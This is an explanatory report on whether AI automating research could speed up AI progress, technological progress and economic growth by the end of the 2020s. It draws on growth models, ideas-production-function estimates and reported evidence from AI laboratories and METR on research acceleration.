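# Could AI-driven innovation speed up technological progress by the end of the 2020s?

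## What a speedup would mean and the argument that AI could cause one

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from the same inputs, for example more grain from the same land and labour. Much of it comes from research and development (R&D), the organised search for new knowledge, products and methods. Some AI developers and forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of this work within a few years, which they think would make technology, and then the whole economy, advance several times faster. Most economists expect a much smaller effect. Standard estimates range from a few hundredths of a percentage point to about one percentage point of extra growth a year.

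### Three kinds of speedup

People who talk of a speedup may mean faster progress in AI, faster progress in technology generally, or faster growth of the economy's output.

For AI, one measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses as a simple yardstick the text-prediction performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to that level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. AI progress would speed up if that yearly factor rose, or if scores on broader tests of capability began to climb faster.

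Economists usually measure a country's output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services it produces in a year. They correct GDP for inflation before comparing years. GDP can grow because more people work, because they have more capital to work with (machines, buildings, chips, software), or because they get more out of the same labour and capital, for example by using better technology. Economists usually measure technological progress as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

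Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for added labour and capital. Suppose GDP grows by 3% in a year in which labour grows by 1% and capital by 3%. If labour has a weight of two thirds and capital one third, the added inputs account for about 1.7 points of growth, and the other 1.3 points count as TFP. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond points out that this remainder includes not only inventions but also better institutions and anything else that changes how efficiently people combine labour and capital.

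AI, technology and economic output need not speed up together. A boom in building data centres raises GDP even without new discoveries. AI can also improve quickly at tasks that matter little outside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. They show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without output accelerating.

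Growth compounds, so modest-looking differences in the yearly rate lead to very different economies:

| Growth a year | Time for output to double | Output after three years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 106 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 115 |
| 15% | about 5 years | 152 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 220 |

The last row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth" in this literature, though some papers use the phrase for any growth whose rate keeps rising. The three-year column covers roughly the time from December 2026 to the end of the decade. Even if output grew 15% a year throughout that period, it would still be well short of double by the end. If growth sped up only in 2029, it would have just one year to affect output.

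### Why growth has been steady

For comparison with these rates, income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor, the internet and the smartphone all arrived in that time, but Jones said in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that none of them moved income far from that trend. His explanation is that growth would have slowed without each of these inventions, and that AI may be the next one that only keeps growth at about 2%.

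Hammond reads the history a little differently, drawing on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. By that measure, the pace of US TFP growth has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. If Philippon is right, a sufficiently general technology can raise the pace. Hammond expects AI to raise it to a new steady level, but not to make it keep rising.

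Why did investment alone not push growth higher? The standard answer comes from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Take an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed technology that produces 100 a year from a capital stock of 200. It invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. At first it adds 20 and loses 10, so the stock grows. But each further machine has fewer workers to run it. If output rises with the cube root of capital, a common approximation, then doubling the stock raises output by only 26%, while the wear doubles. Once capital reaches about 566, output stands at 141, investment and wear are both 28, and growth stops. Investing a larger share of output would move the stopping point upwards and leave it a stopping point. (The result depends on labour being scarce, so machines that could replace workers would change it.)

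In Solow's model, only better technology can keep output per person growing indefinitely, but the model doesn't explain where better technology comes from. Later economists, most notably Paul Romer, traced it to ideas, which, unlike other goods, can be used by any number of people at once. In Jones's example, making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but one new idea can serve all of them. In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate.

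In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the growth it produced, both in the whole economy and in particular products. They report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The fuller tables in the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) show the calculation. They divided R&D spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Then they divided the growth rate by that number and called the result research productivity.

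For chips, the growth rate held at about 35% a year from 1971 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The estimated rise in effort depends on whose spending counts, ranging from 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure to 26-fold on the broadest. For the US economy as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth drifted down and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth where it is. Research productivity mostly fell for crop yields, medicines and listed companies too, although it rose on one of the two measures for cotton.

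### The ideas production function

Economists put these findings into an equation that links new technology to research effort and to the technology already reached. They call it the ideas production function:

(change in A) = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. L is research effort, which includes human researchers, AI systems doing research, and the equipment and computing that both use. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. It is below 1 when doubling the effort less than doubles the results, as happens when two teams chase the same discovery. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research. If β is zero, the equation is Romer's, and constant effort gives constant growth. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. If β is below zero, growth would speed up even if effort stayed fixed, because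 each advance would make the next proportional advance easier. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and note that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors are very far from it.

The steady growth rate follows in two steps. Divide both sides by A, and the left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g:

g = L^λ · A^(−β)

Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. The factor L^λ then grows at λn a year, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg a year. For g to stay constant the two must cancel, so λn = βg, and therefore

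g = λn / β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 4%, technology grows by 1.3% a year. That is close to the figure of about 1.5% that Bloom and colleagues give for US TFP growth, as expected, since they chose β to fit such data. Their estimate of β is 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for chips, the lowest positive value of any case they studied. Research productivity in chips fell fast because the industry kept adding researchers, but each one still produced far more progress than a researcher elsewhere. The difficulty of finding ideas therefore varies enormously between fields, and a figure for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one of them, including AI.

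The formula describes long-run growth rather than growth over three years. Suppose research effort across the whole economy suddenly rose tenfold and then kept growing at 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3 as before. Technology growth would jump from 1.3% to 13% a year, then fall to about 6.6% after three years as the easier discoveries ran out. Technology would by then be about 31% above its starting level, compared with 4% without the jump. Diminishing returns would halve the speedup within the decade but not cancel it.

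That calculation optimistically assumes that industry uses discoveries as soon as researchers make them and that no research is duplicated. Bloom and colleagues note that duplication should matter more when research expands suddenly than when it grows gradually. If λ, the exponent that adjusts research effort for duplication, is 0.75, a value they use as a check, a tenfold increase in effort counts as only a 5.6-fold increase.

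Researchers also dispute what β measures. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links US patents to census records of firms from 1977 onwards. It finds the same gap as Bloom and colleagues, with R&D roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. Yet patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 1% more on R&D went on to obtain about 0.26% more patents; by the 2010s the figure was 0.48%. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. Instead, the part of growth that firms' own patents do not account for declined. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports a study of US manufacturing that also finds rising returns, but with new products and methods losing their value sooner as rivals overtake them.

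Fort and colleagues concede that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and their results don't remove the mismatch between research effort and growth. But the results do bear on where AI would have to help. If ideas have become scarce, more research effort is the remedy, but if the problem is in turning patented inventions into economic growth, AI could multiply inventions with little effect on growth.

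### The argument for a speedup

In the formula, growth depends on n, which has so far depended on people. A country can move workers into research for a while, but in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. AI could remove that limit. Jones describes a route in which AI automates most coding, then helps design better algorithms and chips, which make billions of virtual research assistants possible. These assistants help invent better robots, which take on physical work. He considers each step possible but not certain.

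Better technology would then increase research effort, which would in turn improve technology. Whether this loop makes growth accelerate depends on β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort would have to rise more than eightfold with each doubling of technology. With β at 0.2, as in chips, a rise of about 15% would be enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* frames the question as whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns.

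Set out in full, the case for a speedup by the end of the decade has five premises:

1. AI can do enough AI research to make AI improve faster.
2. Better AI speeds up research in other fields.
3. Firms can build the machines and computing needed in time.
4. The tasks that AI cannot do will not hold back the whole.
5. All this happens before 2030.

The first has a long history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Developers now treat something like it as a practical prospect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from writing all the code themselves, to using snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. But Cunningham and colleagues show that Good's conclusion does not follow from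 automation alone. Even if AI did all AI research, progress could still slow down if returns diminished fast enough or some other input ran short. On their rough estimate, the loop of AI improving AI is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger. A staff note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, argues that measuring this loop is useful because AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and forecasters need to know whether to expect that pace to rise.

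If only this first premise holds, AI improves faster and little else changes. That could happen if AI excelled at problems where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in much of coding and mathematics, and stayed mediocre at the rest. The firms that sell AI might still grow very quickly, and could spend the revenue on more chips, with little visible effect in the national accounts.

If better AI also speeds up research in other fields, discoveries, designs and patents will multiply. But TFP rises only when firms put them to use, which usually means building something. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* finds this step weakly argued. Forecasters of very fast growth tend to assume that gains in thinking will carry over to the physical world, and that robotics is held back more by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of real-world experiments.

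The third premise, on building, has some support for computing. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that World Commerce Review cites. But a faster economy would need more than chips, including laboratories and factories for new drugs, materials and robots.

Even with plentiful machines, output may depend on the tasks that machines do badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, warn that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones calls such tasks weak links. A desktop computer today gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than a user had in the 1970s, but the owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. If the first three premises hold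 and the fourth fails, output rises, perhaps a good deal, and then its growth settles near the pace of the tasks that are still slow to improve.

If all the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but some kinds of speedup don't require all of them. AI that kept improving at its present rate could still make chemists and engineers faster. A large enough investment boom could raise GDP growth for some years with no change in technology. The full claim, that technology and output both advance several times faster before 2030, does require nearly all the premises, and they are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all of them holding at about 33%.

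Much of the disagreement among people who take the argument seriously is about the fifth premise. Jones, who has spent his career studying the 2% line and admits he is biased towards it, believes AI will change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years, but not necessarily in the next five. In the slides for his 2026 essay, he notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and he concludes from simulations that growth could explode, "but slowly". For the same changes to happen in three years, firms would have to build the factories and adopt the new methods while the AI behind them was still being developed.

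## Can AI speed up AI research?

AI systems already write much of the code behind new AI systems. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. But writing code is only part of AI research, and a company could produce far more code without improving its models any faster. The effect on AI progress depends on how much AI adds to research as a whole and how much that extra research improves the next models.

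### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as a loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which let them train more capable AI with the same amount of computing power. More capable AI then does more of the research, so the next algorithms come sooner.

To see when such a loop keeps itself going, suppose that someone makes algorithms 1% more efficient while staff and computing stay fixed. AI becomes slightly more capable, this adds slightly to research effort, and the extra effort eventually makes algorithms more efficient again. If that second gain is 0.5%, the next will be 0.25%, and the whole series adds up to 2%. The loop has doubled the original gain and then died out. If the second gain is larger than the first, every round is larger than the one before, and the acceleration sustains itself. This happens when

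(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. In the ideas production function, this is λ/β. In steady growth, g = λn/β, so the return also equals g/n, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and 5 for computer chips.

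They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Among past models, tripling training computing was associated with a gain of about seven points. Their formula uses a coefficient of 6.5, so a 1% increase in computing adds 0.065 points. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

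How much research effort responds to capabilities is the hardest of the three values to measure. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If the other two values are 1 and 6.5, the product of the three exceeds 1 when each additional index point adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, are one point apart, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from the older model to the newer one made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

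Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Making engineers four times as fast also doesn't make experiments run four times as fast.

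At 9%, the product is a little under 0.6, so a 1% gain in algorithms eventually grows to more than 2%. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can more than double the effect of hiring researchers or buying chips.

The threshold of 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. Putting some of them into the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these thresholds:

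| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, a response of 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a staff note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

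Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the earliest models were almost useless for research. The average over 16 points may therefore understate what the latest point added, because it starts from a level with no clear benefit.

### Faster progress on some tasks only

The feedback loop in AI research depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, and AI will probably help with some kinds of this work much more than others. It helps most where tests are quick and need little compute, such as finding better ways to prompt a model or run it on existing chips. A new model architecture is harder, because researchers may need a large training run to find out whether it works.

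Such uneven help can produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Imagine a training process with two steps that each use half of the computing, where AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total computing by 45%. Eliminating that step's computing entirely would cut the total by 50%, so little more can be gained until AI can improve the other step as well. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already runs a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

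Even a lasting acceleration in algorithms might improve only narrow capabilities. AI might then solve old mathematical problems within months, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect advances in games and perhaps computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each advance in algorithms kept improving them about as much as it does now, and a lack of data on practical work could prevent that. Still, an AI system built to score well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

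### What could weaken the loop

The most discussed limit is computing power for experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of research labour and experiments to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

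The reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and AI systems may learn what is worth testing faster than people do. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, accounts for scarce experimental computing and still estimates a return to research between 0.5 and 2. The question remains open because that range extends well above and below 1.

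Some algorithms may also help only in very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the amount of training computing multiplied by either that amount or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With computing at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until someone buys more computing. If real AI worked this way, automated research on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop raising capability.

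But the pattern may only reflect what developers were looking for. They expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to seek algorithms that make good use of it. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with the amount they already have.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent improvements in algorithms actually come from better data. Developers may be able to gain only once from filtering the text that models learn from. However, AI systems might themselves produce later kinds of training data, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring.

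Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. The ideas production function allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He writes that a robot factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined it, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The same holds for training runs. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

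Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model. Useful research effort is either the effort available or the amount that current methods of dividing and combining work can absorb, whichever is smaller. Progress then depends on how fast that ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusions stand.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, only later.
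- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell offers several replies to his own argument. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot at once. AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which helps even when adding more of them does not. Currently, though, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem to see when they start duplicating work.

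The last objection is that AI may quickly use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree:

apples left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and robot picking, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples, and people have already picked half the crop evenly across the tree. Of the original crop, 30% is then left within the robot's reach and 20% beyond it. The robot can pick the 30%, but running it again yields no more apples. People then continue at the same proportional pace as before, but with more apples already picked. Each new generation of AI would likewise cause one jump in progress, with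 no lasting rise in the rate.

The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collected up to March 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had an AI agent spend two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together gave an 11% improvement. In a public contest, participants cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, an optimisation method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each.

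New models can find harder improvements than earlier ones could, and human discoveries also make new improvements possible for AI agents. Because companies release models so often, Cunningham and Shetty expect the resulting jumps in progress to blend into a fairly smooth line. In their model, acceleration can even sustain itself if each generation of AI improves the next by more than it was itself improved. Whether that happens depends on how many simple improvements are still undiscovered.

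### If AI did all the research

People still do much of the work of improving AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI did all of it. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would then let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether software progress would accelerate depends mainly on whether the return to research exceeds 1.

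Epoch AI's estimates of past returns to software research include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought also cites an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) for AI software, which accounts for new abilities and limited computing power for experiments. Forethought concludes that the software loop alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration.

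AI could also design better chips. Forethought starts from a past return of about 5 in chip research and reduces it to 3, because human work is only about 60% of the inputs. It doubles this to 6, because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more of it. It then lowers the figure to 4 because the easier discoveries are running out, and hedges further because experts believe present chip technology is approaching physical limits. Forethought gives this loop only a 65% chance, despite a return far above 1, because these steps are rough.

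The third loop is chip production, in which robots build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would raise output further, so Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of sustaining an acceleration. It gives software and chip design together a 75% chance, and all three loops together a 90% chance.

These probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the work and that regulation and other human decisions do not interfere. They are also not tied to dates. The software loop has the lowest probability, but it matters most for a speedup before 2030 because it does not have to wait for new factories.

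### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

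In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began describing its agents as automated research interns, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). The agents fail at two thirds of the tasks that take half a day or more, so they need a good deal of supervision. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on self-improvement skills, while its predecessor scored 41.7%. Huxiu notes that outsiders cannot interpret these scores because OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them.

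A survey in the same update suggests a smaller gain from the agents. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. Researchers who would give up 40% of their team must think the remaining 60% could do about as much with agents as the full team could without them. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive, and the answer about computing implies about 1.4 times. Both figures are based on hypothetical choices, but they are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

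People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model that OpenAI has rated "High" for its ability to improve AI.

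So far, model progress has sped up much less than the use of agents has grown. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the work agents do per researcher each day grew 11-fold, from half of an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days. Yet OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, and some of the difference may come from differences between the two versions of the index. The newest agents may also have arrived too recently to affect the models in that comparison.

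### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence of a larger speedup comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

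The result surprised some close observers of the field. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic's own estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

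Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. The comparison may overstate the past year's speedup if progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the speedup may not extend to messier work. A speedup limited to well-specified tasks would be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term.

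METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain, and it believes that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock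 market listing, for which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

The staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a roughly tenfold gain over 16 index points would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the newest AI models score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is smaller than the twelvefold figure suggests. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. METR (2026) had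 already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Even a true doubling would not show that progress now sustains itself. A loop with a strength of 0.6 can more than double the effect of other inputs, and both staff and computing kept growing during the year. No laboratory has run the test needed to show self-sustaining acceleration, which is to hold those inputs fixed and see whether progress still gets faster.

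METR looked for limits that might end the speedup and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

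### Tests outside the laboratories

Other researchers have tested whether AI can carry out open-ended research or improve itself. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked more than 100 language-processing researchers to take part in a comparison of AI and human research ideas, and the AI ideas rated highly next to the human ones. Carrying out a project is harder for AI than proposing one. Cunningham and colleagues report that Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research in 2026 and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in doing it.

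Systems that revise themselves have made limited gains. Huxiu describes one called AIDE² that ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. These versions also did better on tasks the system had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at making the next improvement, which a self-reinforcing loop would require.

In November 2026 a group from six US universities reported that a medium-sized model had edited its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Across eight sessions in the main experiment, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either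 made no edit or damaged themselves. No other group has yet repeated the experiment.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys many such studies. Some systems keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. None of the studies shows that self-improvement reliably accelerates. However, most academic groups use smaller models and far less computing power than the leading companies, so their results are a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

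### Pauses and pressure to slow down

AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Short pauses make little difference to progress over several years. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, and pauses would have to fill half the year to cancel a twofold speedup. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the period up to October, so it already includes any time the company lost to pauses before then.

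Moving researchers to other work could have a longer effect. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The extra work came partly from new staff and partly from existing researchers who changed fields, which probably left less effort for making models more capable.

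Local opposition to data centres may matter more than either, since training and experiments both depend on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. If the loop needs more computing for every further improvement, cancellations on that scale would slow it long after a two-week pause ended.

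## Would better AI speed up research in other fields?

Better AI will speed up technological progress as a whole only if it also raises research effort in chemistry, medicine, engineering and the many other fields behind productivity growth. The size of the speedup would depend on whether research effort rises once or keeps rising, and on what share of research work AI can do.

### A tenfold jump in research effort

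To put dates on the earlier example of a tenfold jump in research effort, suppose that AI causes the jump in every field at the start of 2027, and that effort then goes on growing at its old rate n of 4% a year. If technology A starts at 1, the ideas production function gives its level after t years:

A^β = 1 + 10^λ · (e^(λnt) − 1)

The table shows the level of technology up to the end of 2029 for two pairs of values, starting from 100. Without the jump, both pairs would give growth of 1.3% a year and a final level of 104.

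| Date | Growth a year (λ = 1, β = 3) | Level | Growth a year (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 13.3% | 100 | 4.2% | 100 |
| End of 2027 | 9.9% | 112.1 | 4.0% | 104.2 |
| End of 2028 | 7.9% | 122.4 | 3.9% | 108.4 |
| End of 2029 | 6.6% | 131.5 | 3.7% | 112.6 |

The boost fades because of diminishing returns to research. With β = 3, the effort needed for a further 1% gain rises with the cube of technology. Once technology is 31.5% higher, that gain takes 2.3 times as much effort, so the same number of researchers produces only 44% as much growth as at the start. The number of researchers has grown by 13% in the meantime, which offsets little of this decline.

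When λ is 0.5, duplicated work shrinks the boost from the start, since ten times the effort counts as only 3.2 times as much. Growth then fades more slowly, because researchers have used up fewer of the available discoveries. Past growth rates don't show which pair of values is more accurate, because both fit them equally well. In the very long run, both pairs make technology 2.15 times as high as it would otherwise have been, but most of that gain takes decades to arrive.

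To hold growth at 13%, research effort would have to keep rising by about 49% a year after the jump. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, so people who expect a lasting speedup assume that the research done by AI will keep growing.

### A century in a decade

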